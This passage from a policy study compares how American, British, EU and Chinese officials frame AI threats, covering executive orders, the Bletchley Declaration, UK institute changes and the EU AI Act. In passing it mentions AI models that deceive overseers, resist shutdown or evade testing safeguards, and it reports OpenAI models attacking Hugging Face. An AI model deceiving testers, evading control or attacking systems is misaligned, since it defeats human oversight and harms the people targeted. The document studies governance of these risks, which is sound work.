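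Xi's phrase "human control" does not specify which humans. In a state where the Party leads everything, an AI system that escapes human control has also escaped the Party's control, so officials can fear both without separating them. This may not matter much for testing, since either fear is a reason to check whether a model resists shutdown. Political rumours are different. Chen puts them first, but a foreign tester would have no reason to measure them in the same way.

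Stronger evidence would be a decision that put China at a disadvantage, such as regulators holding back a leading Chinese model solely because it had evaded its testers. Neither TC260's principles nor Qing Yuan's essay contains a commitment to do that, and Chen's published remedies do not include it.

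## What American officials and documents call a threat

After the United States changed presidents in January 2025, the new White House dropped much of what its predecessor had called dangerous and named other threats instead, whereas China's leaders have kept the same security doctrine since 2014 and added dangers to it. Officials in Washington now describe the threat in three competing ways. In the rival-state account, a foreign government, nearly always China's, will overtake the United States in AI or steal its technology. In the dangerous-model account, an AI model could help someone make a weapon or could escape human control. In the regulation account, rules written in the name of safety could cripple American companies and give away their lead. Officials often combine two or three of these accounts in one document, so it helps to check which danger the proposed measures address.

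### Threat and risk in 25 American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, studied 25 "speech acts" from American government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the press, represented by CNN and *The New York Times*. They found the government texts by searching executive departments' websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI alongside national security, technological risks or emerging threats, and they deliberately kept texts that contradicted one another. They marked passages with 30 labels, some from securitization theory and others added after a first reading, and counted how often each label appeared and which ones appeared together. "Security" appeared 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255.

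They found two "grammars", or patterns of argument, in the government texts. In the threat grammar, an identifiable enemy is about to harm something that must survive, which justifies secrecy and action outside the normal rules. In the risk grammar, which they take from research on climate policy, certain conditions could lead to harm even without an enemy, which justifies precautions such as monitoring, safety margins and regulation. A few texts fit neither grammar, such as a September 2024 State Department statement that treated AI as a subject of ordinary politics.

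Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted 696 references to China in the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created to advise the president and Congress. Labels for militarization made up 10.67 per cent of all labels in that report, against 1.60 per cent in President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Labels for regulation made up 3.34 per cent in the report and 20.32 per cent in the order. The researchers attribute the difference mostly to the institutions' jobs, since defence bodies look for adversaries and civilian departments look for things to manage. They also noticed that most of the threat-based documents came from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call this inconclusive, partly because an order Trump signed in 2020 leaned towards the language of risk.

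Describing AI as a threat draws money and attention towards beating a rival. In 2024, for example, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. Describing AI as a risk leads to testing, reporting and safeguards, though it can also make people feel permanently insecure. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the language of risk, and hope that AI will eventually become a matter of ordinary policymaking.

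They also argue that the effects of securitization depend less on what is being protected (the referent object) than on how officials frame the threat and which measures they choose. A government that fears a biological attack on its own citizens may make developers limit what their models can do in biology, which also protects people in other countries. Similarly, if Washington forces companies to guard their model weights (the files that contain a trained model) against Chinese spies, the weights will also be harder for terrorists to steal. This argument bears on shared tests because it supports the expectation that states can cooperate while fearing different things, but it does not come from the counting.

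Twenty-five texts can show which ways of talking about AI were in use in Washington, but not how common each was or whether they persuaded anyone. The counts also depend heavily on each document's subject. The Congressional Research Service report *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* scored 43.7 per cent for militarization, but the service writes background papers for legislators, and one on military AI will mention the military often. The corpus ends before Trump's second term, when the official position changed most.

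### Emergency powers in the language of risk

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, aimed to protect an unusually wide range of people and interests. Its eight principles covered workers, consumers, privacy and civil rights as well as safety and national security. Biden wrote that his administration would not tolerate AI that further disadvantaged people already too often denied equal opportunity. He also promised to promote safety and security principles with other nations, "including our competitors".

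The dangerous-model account appeared in a definition. A "dual-use foundation model" was a large general-purpose model that posed a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. The order gave three examples of how a model might do so:

- It could make it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- It could enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
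- It could evade human control or oversight through deception.

Biden directed the Commerce Department to require developers of such models to report their training plans, their protections for model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the department wrote its own definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

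Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the order as risk-based. Its vocabulary supports this, but a count of words would miss the unusual legal powers behind it. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. To cover foreign customers who trained large models on American cloud computers, he relied on emergency economic powers and a national emergency over cyberattacks that an earlier president had declared. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug makers and airlines routinely file similar reports without any securitization. But Biden used security powers to demand the AI reports, which let him act without a new vote in Congress.

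It also made the measures easy to undo. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). In another order that month, he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

### Regulation as the danger

Vice President JD Vance first presented the new position abroad at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, and contrasted this with the "safety" in the title of an earlier summit. He warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Vance treated the American AI industry and its lead as what needed protection, and cautious regulators at home and European laws on online content and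 data protection as the threats. He said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments increasing pressure on its technology companies.

Later in the speech, in a passage quoted in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance accused hostile foreign adversaries of using AI to rewrite history, spy on users and censor speech, and promised to block them. The threats he described were to free expression and the security of other nations.

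Vance's warning about regulation only partly fits securitization theory. It sounds like a securitizing move because he warned that something valuable could die, but he wanted freedom from the rules for companies, whereas the theory describes speakers who seek it for the state.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a related argument on 3 June 2025, when he turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain had already dropped "Safety" from its own institute's name. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In effect, he accused his predecessors of false securitization. In the same statement, he promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards".

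Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, found this language "somewhat contradictory" and thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. But MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by an advocacy group, thought the institute's core mission was continuing under another name. Both readings fit the list of duties that came with the statement. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which is close to the old institute's purpose. It was also to examine adversaries' AI for back doors, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

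CAISI, a small office, thus acquired duties under all three accounts of the threat. A foreign government might want to use CAISI's biology questions but hesitate because the office also has orders to secure American dominance, much as it might hesitate over a standards forum that China founded in Shanghai.

### The Action Plan

The White House published its plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. The copy in AGORA, a database of policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), discusses regulation first. Officials called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy" and proposed withholding some federal money from states with restrictive AI laws. They also proposed reviewing investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, had opened under Biden.

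The plan also dealt with what models say. It directed CAISI to research leading Chinese models and, as appropriate, publish evaluations of their "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". It set a political condition for American models too, since the government would buy only from developers whose systems were "free from top-down ideological bias". The plan also called for revising the government's AI risk framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

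The threat in these clauses is foreign and domestic propaganda, and the things threatened are free speech and "American values". This threat resembles the first of Chen Yixin's six risks, political rumours that hostile forces spread with AI. Both governments want to check AI for political content, but neither could accept the other's idea of a correct answer. The clauses may also make it harder to cooperate on other tests. Wang Lihong's complaint about test reports that smear other countries' technology could easily apply to CAISI's assignment.

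Dangerous models appear near the end of the plan, which calls for CAISI to test the most capable systems together with their developers. Officials justified testing American models on the grounds that, because the United States leads in AI, the risks in its models are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". The test would be the same if the worry were an American terrorist using an American chatbot. But the officials' reason affects who may see the results, because governments tend to keep what they learn about an enemy's weapons secret.

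Most of the hazards survived the change of president:

| Hazard | Order 14110 (October 2023) | Lutnick's statement (June 2025) | Action Plan (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Named | Named, as biosecurity | Named |
| Chemical weapons | Named | Named | Named |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Named | Not named | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named, as cybersecurity | Named |
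| Models that evade human control | Named | Not named | A research subject, not on the list of security risks |

Lutnick was only giving examples, so the gaps in his list may mean little. The change in the last row is more informative. The Action Plan says that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence. It proposes a research programme on interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and control, led by the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Biden's order had treated a model that deceives its overseers as a danger to the public, whereas the Action Plan treats an unpredictable model more like unreliable military equipment. Officials could use the same test for disobedience to address either concern.

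Developers' duties changed much more between Biden and Trump than the hazards officials named. Biden required companies to report their test results, while Trump's officials asked them to cooperate voluntarily. Trump's AI Action Plan is firmer about synthetic DNA. It would require research institutions that receive federal money to buy it from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and it would enforce this rather than rely on voluntary promises. The White House also wanted allies to adopt the same approach.

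### From "hoax" to guardrails

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the memorandum aims to speed up adoption and requires systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable". Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) adds that agencies must guard the most advanced models, and the data centres that run them, from foreign adversaries. The memorandum treats America's military and intelligence strength as the thing to protect, and foreign theft and manipulation as the main threat.

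Trump also issued an executive order that month, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It provided for a joint effort with AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure to find software flaws and distribute repairs. Models had become good at finding such flaws, so the order was in effect a measure against dangerous models, though it was not labeled as one. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* describes the order's reviews of frontier models, the most capable ones, as voluntary.

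In July, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited the attack in September when he called for slower development. Trump replied with a series of posts on 14 September. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said only China was happy about the campaign against AI. He wrote that the one guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On the same day, TC260 in Beijing published a framework that identified AI as a possible threat to human survival.

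Basu (2026) notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump put AI fears in the same category as climate change, his impeachments and the investigation into his links with Russia. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had already spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump was trying to take humanity's survival off the agenda, which Vuori describes as one response to a macrosecuritization. But he presented the American AI boom as under threat from the people who warn about AI, to China's benefit, rather than returning AI to calm administration. Like Beijing, he suspected that a slowdown would favour the other side.

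Trump also claimed that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. ABC News mentions that the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk and that the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. Trump took credit for restraining an AI company while denying that the technology needed any restraint other than him. He was justifying past acts, which is one of the purposes Vuori lists.

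Within three weeks he had changed course, at least in tone. Trump met AI executives at the White House in late September and said they had signed a voluntary accord. On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", using his new name for AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members it knew of as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, has the trade commission's chairman leading the group jointly with Clayton.)

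The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that Trump sees AI as a security matter. But he told the group to keep America in the lead and protect the interests of all Americans, and he did not mention dangerous models. None of the four officials comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

By November Trump acknowledged that AI itself could do harm and accepted some limits on it, but competition with China still restricted what he would do. Reuters, in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026), quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

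The Republican chairs of two House committees published a report the next day on Chinese models with downloadable weights. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) says American firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash have adopted these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. The chairs see a security risk that would take years to remove. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives. They want to protect the country's infrastructure and technological independence, and the threat is reliance on a rival's software, even if the software works as intended.

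### Which accounts found an audience

The rival-state account has the widest audience, and presidents from both parties have acted on it. Biden used emergency powers to monitor foreign customers of American cloud companies. Trump's Action Plan keeps the existing export controls on advanced chips, proposes further controls on chipmaking equipment, and suggests checking where chips are after they are sold. Restricting a major trading partner's access to a whole class of technology in peacetime is exceptional in trade policy, even though officials now administer many of these restrictions as routine licensing.

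On 16 April 2026, Congress's select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Mahmood testified that the government had to counter an "escalating campaign to steal and subvert American AI". Chan (2026) was calmer, telling the same committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to strengthen many industries and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence.

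Support for exceptional measures against dangerous models is harder to establish. Biden did not need to win support for his 2023 measures, because he relied on laws Congress had passed decades earlier. Since those measures ended, the government has mostly asked companies to act voluntarily. The ban on Anthropic's model went further, but it was temporary and applied to one company. Trump's move from "hoax" to "guardrails" in about two months suggests that the warnings had some effect. But ABC News reported in September that AI was becoming a political liability for him, which may explain the change just as well.

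The view that regulation is itself a threat changed government policy, mostly by ordinary means. A president may revoke a predecessor's order, and the federal government often attaches conditions to its money to influence the states. The industry that Vance set out to protect was divided. Amodei, Altman and Musk asked for more government oversight, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Trump that the alarm was excessive. The view is persuasive largely because China is close behind. Otherwise, slower American development would cost money and delay useful products, but it would be difficult to call that a national danger.

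### Congress, the White House and the testers

The House chairs and the select committee focus first on China, so their remedies concern theft, supply chains and bans on foreign products. But Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wanted a probe into whether the administration was moving too fast without adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web. Congress is also working on research policy. In January 2026 a House subcommittee examined the Action Plan to prepare legislation renewing the national AI research programme, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

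The White House has been the least consistent of the three. A foreign government could no longer have relied on Biden's offer to work with competitors after January 2025, and by November it would have been wrong to treat Trump's September posts as settled policy. A testing agreement that depends on how a president describes the threat may not last long once that description changes.

CAISI and its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency, have had a steadier task. Under both presidents, officials told them to work on tests for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks. TC260 names these hazards too, and adds models that resist shutdown or deceive their testers, which Lutnick did not list. In the hazards it covers, the American testers' assignment is therefore closer to the Chinese committee's than the speeches of either country's leaders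 suggest. But CAISI may not be free to share its tests, because it develops some of its evaluations with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and it is supposed to use its work to find out how far ahead of China the United States is.

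## What British and European Union officials and documents call a threat

British ministers have changed their description of the danger from AI twice since 2023, each time with only a speech and a press release, much as in Washington. The European Union wrote its description into a law, the AI Act, which the European Parliament and national governments can only amend together. The EU's list of dangers has therefore been more stable than Britain's, although in 2026 legislators postponed some of the rules attached to it.

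### The Bletchley Declaration

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government published the summit's joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which lists 28 countries and the European Union as represented. It is a rare statement about AI dangers that the UK, the EU, China and the United States all share.

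The governments began with AI that people already encounter in housing, employment, education, health and justice. They wrote that human rights, fairness, bias and privacy needed attention, and called these issues "critically important". They then turned to frontier models, where they saw two sources of danger: people who misuse a model on purpose, and models that do not do what people intend. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

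The declaration names no enemy and is meant to protect people everywhere. Its claim is therefore universal, as in a macrosecuritization, but the governments proposed only research, testing tools, more openness from companies and further summits, which all belong to ordinary politics.

They also accepted that each country might classify risks according to its "national circumstances". They agreed on the hazard, one of the five layers of a standard, and left the other four open. The breadth of the list probably helped them agree, since it covered the concerns of both a government worried about biased hiring software and one worried about engineered viruses.

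### From "Safety" to "Security"

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute the same year. According to Meyer (2025), the institute was meant to deal with chemical and biological weapons and the possible loss of control of a superintelligent AI, but it also focused partly on misinformation and bias. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy, three days after Vance's speech in Paris.

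The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would study weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) on criminal misuse, and the institute would assess risks with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

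| Concern | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Renaming of UK AISI, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | Named | Set aside, for other parts of Kyle's department |
| Disinformation | Named | Not named |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named only as "biotechnology" | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Named, with a new team |
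| Loss of control | Named | Named in Kyle's speech, missing from the press release |

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle justified the change partly by saying that the new name matched "what most people would expect" such an institute to do. He also argued that its scientists should not decide what counts as discrimination, because "They are not politicians – nor should they be." The government was still working on bias through a separate programme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which Kyle (2025) cited in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament. He also tied security to economic growth, since businesses will only use AI that they trust. The timing suggests that he may also have been thinking of Washington, though he gave only domestic reasons.

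Kyle and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that little was changing. Hogarth said the focus had been on security from the start. His claim is mostly true of the weapons and cyber work but hard to reconcile with the institute's original interest in bias. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports the objections of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and experts' concern about a shift from "safety" to "national security". The AI Now Institute, in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, saw the government turning towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that the models' own weaknesses could threaten national security.

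The critics were right about the institute's new partners and vocabulary. But Britain was still worried about runaway AI, although the press release alone could have suggested otherwise. Kyle told the Munich audience that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that countries must avoid it "at all costs". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.

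Kyle promised in the same speech that the institute's tests would not be a barrier to selling AI in Britain. He made the claim and the warning of a securitizing move, but although "at all costs" sounds like a demand for exceptional measures, he asked for almost nothing that normal rules would forbid.

The larger change was in whom the governments said they would protect. At Bletchley they had spoken of "the good of all". In Munich, Kyle spoke of risks to "our people, their way of life" and the country's sovereignty and stability. He instructed the institute to test models from any country, and said that Britain could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with its allies. China, which had been a guest at Bletchley, is not an ally. This restriction matters more for shared testing than dropping bias from the list, because the institute was still examining the catastrophic capabilities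 that China's TC260 also names.

### A prime minister's warning

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and by the end of November had put humanity back into the official description of the threat. On 30 November he read from a letter that UK AISI had sent him the day before to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the MPs who chair other parliamentary committees, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could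 outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham called this "a dangerous tipping point" and said that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his principles: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and the United States, to adopt these principles as a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs it in 2027.

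He also offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries and, unlike Kyle, did not limit the offer to allies. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. It is too early to know whether the offer includes the sensitive questions and results needed for a shared weapons test.

Burnham's warning resembles the one in Qing Yuan's *Qiushi* essay, published two weeks earlier. Both describe a danger to everyone and recommend diplomacy. Vuori would probably treat the Manchester Compact as a bid for leadership as well. Burnham denied that Britain had "a monopoly on the wisdom" and presented its role as bringing others together.

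In Britain, ministers discuss cyberattacks more than any other AI danger. Burnham said that AI had probably helped the attackers who forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline in November. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. The government set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

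### Britain's missing AI law

Britain had no law on frontier models in early December 2026. The closest measure was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten security rules for essential services and data centres and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release from October, said ministers would consider also using the bill against loss of control and would look at ways to report near misses. AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control.

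Later that month the government proposed a new clause for the bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The clause comes closer to an exceptional power than anything else the government has proposed, and it resembles the invented minister's request. Unlike the invented minister, the government put its proposal in an ordinary bill, which Parliament can amend or reject.

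Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that British ministers disagreed about which risks the rules should address and how strict to make them. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) says Burnham wants common international principles before a dedicated AI bill and has set no timetable for the bill.

Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds went further on 6 December, when he told the BBC that he rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He said that no single country could pass such a law, as Constantin reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026). Companies in the United States and China develop most advanced models, and Reynolds feared that a British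 law could cut the country off from the newest ones. Vance, by contrast, had worried that regulation would cripple an American industry.

In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The first is that nobody has defined which harms are acceptable and where the risk thresholds lie. The committee also pointed out that UK AISI is not a regulator. Companies let it test their models voluntarily, so it has no guarantee of seeing a model before release and no power to act if it disagrees with the company about the danger. The committee's MPs want measures including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention on AI safety.

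Another parliamentary committee, on human rights, had called in September for comprehensive AI legislation. The government replied on 20 November that existing regulators would continue to have a role. Concern for rights therefore persists in Parliament, even though Kyle removed bias from the testers' remit.

Burnham's audience largely accepted his description of the danger and then asked for stronger legal powers than his ministers wanted to take, which reverses the usual roles in securitization theory. Dependence on foreign companies and disagreement within the government hold Britain back much more than doubts about the threat do.

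### AI as a product that can injure people

The EU, by contrast, started from product safety law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT, and modelled much of it on the rules for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Article 3(2) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Rights are an unusual concern for product rules, because a hiring program can discriminate against people in a way that a faulty lift cannot.

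Al-Maamari (2025), in *Between Innovation and Oversight*, compares the four governments' approaches and describes the Act's four tiers:

- Unacceptable. The law bans a few uses outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment.
- High. AI used in medical diagnosis, critical infrastructure or recruitment, for example, must meet requirements on data, record-keeping and human oversight before anyone sells it.
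- Limited. People must be told certain things, for instance that they are talking to a machine.
- Minimal. Most other software, such as a spam filter, faces no new duties.

Companies can't always tell which risk tier their AI systems fall into. Al-Maamari cites a study of more than 100 AI systems in which 18 per cent were classed as high-risk, 42 per cent were classed as low-risk, and the classification of the other 40 per cent was unclear.

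Under these rules, the danger depends mostly on what people use the AI for. The same language model may be harmless in a video game and high-risk when it ranks job applicants. The prospect that a product will hurt someone is enough to justify the rules, and officials don't need to identify an enemy or an emergency. Chinese and American companies that meet the requirements may sell their products like any other company.

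The EU also had legal reasons to avoid talking about enemies. Its treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission can regulate a common market much more easily than it can declare an emergency. Its calm language is therefore uncertain evidence of what European leaders fear, since a member state's defence minister may sound more like Chen Yixin or an American official.

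### Systemic risk

General-purpose models did not fit the product approach well, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. Legislators dealt with this by adding a second kind of danger, which they called systemic risk. The definition in Article 3(65) has four parts:

- The source. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
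- The scale. It must have a significant impact on the EU market.
- The reason for the impact. This may be the model's reach, or its actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole".
- The spread. The harm must be able to travel at scale along the value chain, meaning from the developer through the companies that build on the model to their customers.

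The third part changes what the law protects. The product rules mainly cover injuries to particular people, whereas a systemic risk can threaten public security or a whole society. The fourth explains why the model itself needs rules. If a thousand companies build products on one model, a flaw in the model may turn up in all their products, and none of them can fix it alone.

Regulators also need to decide which models count. Under Article 51, they presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. A common estimate of the operations is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learned from). A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is just above the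 threshold.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. It needs this power because the number of operations shows how much computation went into training, not how dangerous the model is. A small model trained on biological data could be more useful to a weapon maker than a huge one trained on novels. Biden's order addressed the same problem with a separate, lower limit for biological data. Its general limit was ten times the EU's.

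The developer of a model above the 10^25 threshold must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail on the testing. Crossing the threshold does not make a model illegal or mean that it has failed a test. The threshold determines which models must be evaluated, and regulators must find the standard for passing elsewhere.

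Recital 110, in the explanatory preamble to the EU AI Act, gives examples of systemic risk. They include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. They also include harmful bias and disinformation, which Britain left off its institute's list in 2025. European and British testers could therefore share a biology test but still disagree about whether to test for discrimination.

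### Von der Leyen and the risk of extinction

On 13 September 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" in her annual speech to the European Parliament. The warning came from a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, had published that May. The signatories wanted governments to treat the danger as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war.

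Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite the speech as evidence that stories about catastrophic AI already influence political decisions. They also mention that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has often warned about such risks, became chair of one of the groups writing the EU's Code of Practice. They consider this influence harmful because speculation about runaway machines may distract from problems such as the power of large technology companies.

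Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk but did not trace the drafting of the Act, so their evidence does not show that the speech changed the law. Bengio took up his post after the Act passed, so his appointment can help explain the code but not the Act.

The order of events suggests that von der Leyen's warning had a limited effect. The European Parliament had already voted in June 2023, three months before her speech, for special duties on the developers of large general models. In November, two months after the speech, three of the largest member states, France, Germany and Italy, still opposed binding rules for these models and preferred codes of conduct. Negotiators agreed on the systemic-risk rules in December, and by then they had also seen Biden's order, which set its own computing limit.

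The legislators did not mention extinction when they defined systemic risk in the AI Act, but in recital 110 they referred to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same ten words appear in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU had joined about five weeks before negotiators agreed on the Act, and the legislators attributed the concern to "international approaches". Some of the language of catastrophe therefore entered the Act, most likely through the declaration, which China and the United States had also accepted. Von der Leyen's speech may have made this language more respectable in Brussels, but the duties on general models would probably have existed without the speech.

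Even in the speech, where she made the strongest possible claim about a threat, von der Leyen asked for nothing exceptional. She wanted legislators to finish the AI Act, which had already been in the ordinary legislative process for two years. She also proposed an international panel of experts like the one on climate change and offered European start-ups time on public supercomputers.

### Whether the law normalises the threat

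Some scholars would say the EU normally deals with danger this way. In a 2012 article on climate policy, Olaf Corry, a scholar of international relations, distinguished securitization from "riskification", which closely resembles the risk grammar in the American texts. The political scientist Regine Paul interprets the AI Act's risk categories as a way to build a competitive European market for AI. On both readings, the law handles a frightening technology through forms, inspections and fines, and officials never need to suspend normal politics.

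A comparison with the United States supports this view. Biden used security powers to make developers report their safety tests. The EU imposed similar duties under its powers over the internal market, after more than three years of proposals, amendments and votes. Whether a measure is exceptional therefore depends on how it was adopted as well as what it requires. How it was adopted also affects how easily it can be undone, since no single European politician can repeal the AI Act the way Trump revoked Biden's order.

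The word "normalise" fits the product rules less well, because it implies that an emergency came first, and Europe had no AI emergency when the Commission proposed them in 2021. They are closer to Wæver's idea of keeping an issue out of security language from the start. The word fits the rules on systemic risk better, because they incorporated fears of weapons and loss of control that politicians were voicing in dramatic terms at the time.

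The Act also lets the Commission demand access to a model and, if necessary, order a company to withdraw it from the European market. The Commission would not have to ask for emergency powers to remove a dangerous model. The sociological camp would look for security in this kind of routine authority. But courts can review the Commission's decisions, and regulators have long had similar powers over dangerous toys and machines, so the case for calling the Act securitization remains weak.

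In September 2026 the Commission joined the leaders of 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI and perhaps an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), warns of "serious risks to safety and security" and mentions AI systems that had got around testing safeguards. It expresses more alarm than the AI Act does. But the Act already requires developers to test the most capable models, so on this point the Commission was mostly asking other governments to adopt what Europe treats as ordinary regulation.

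### Enforcement and delay in 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

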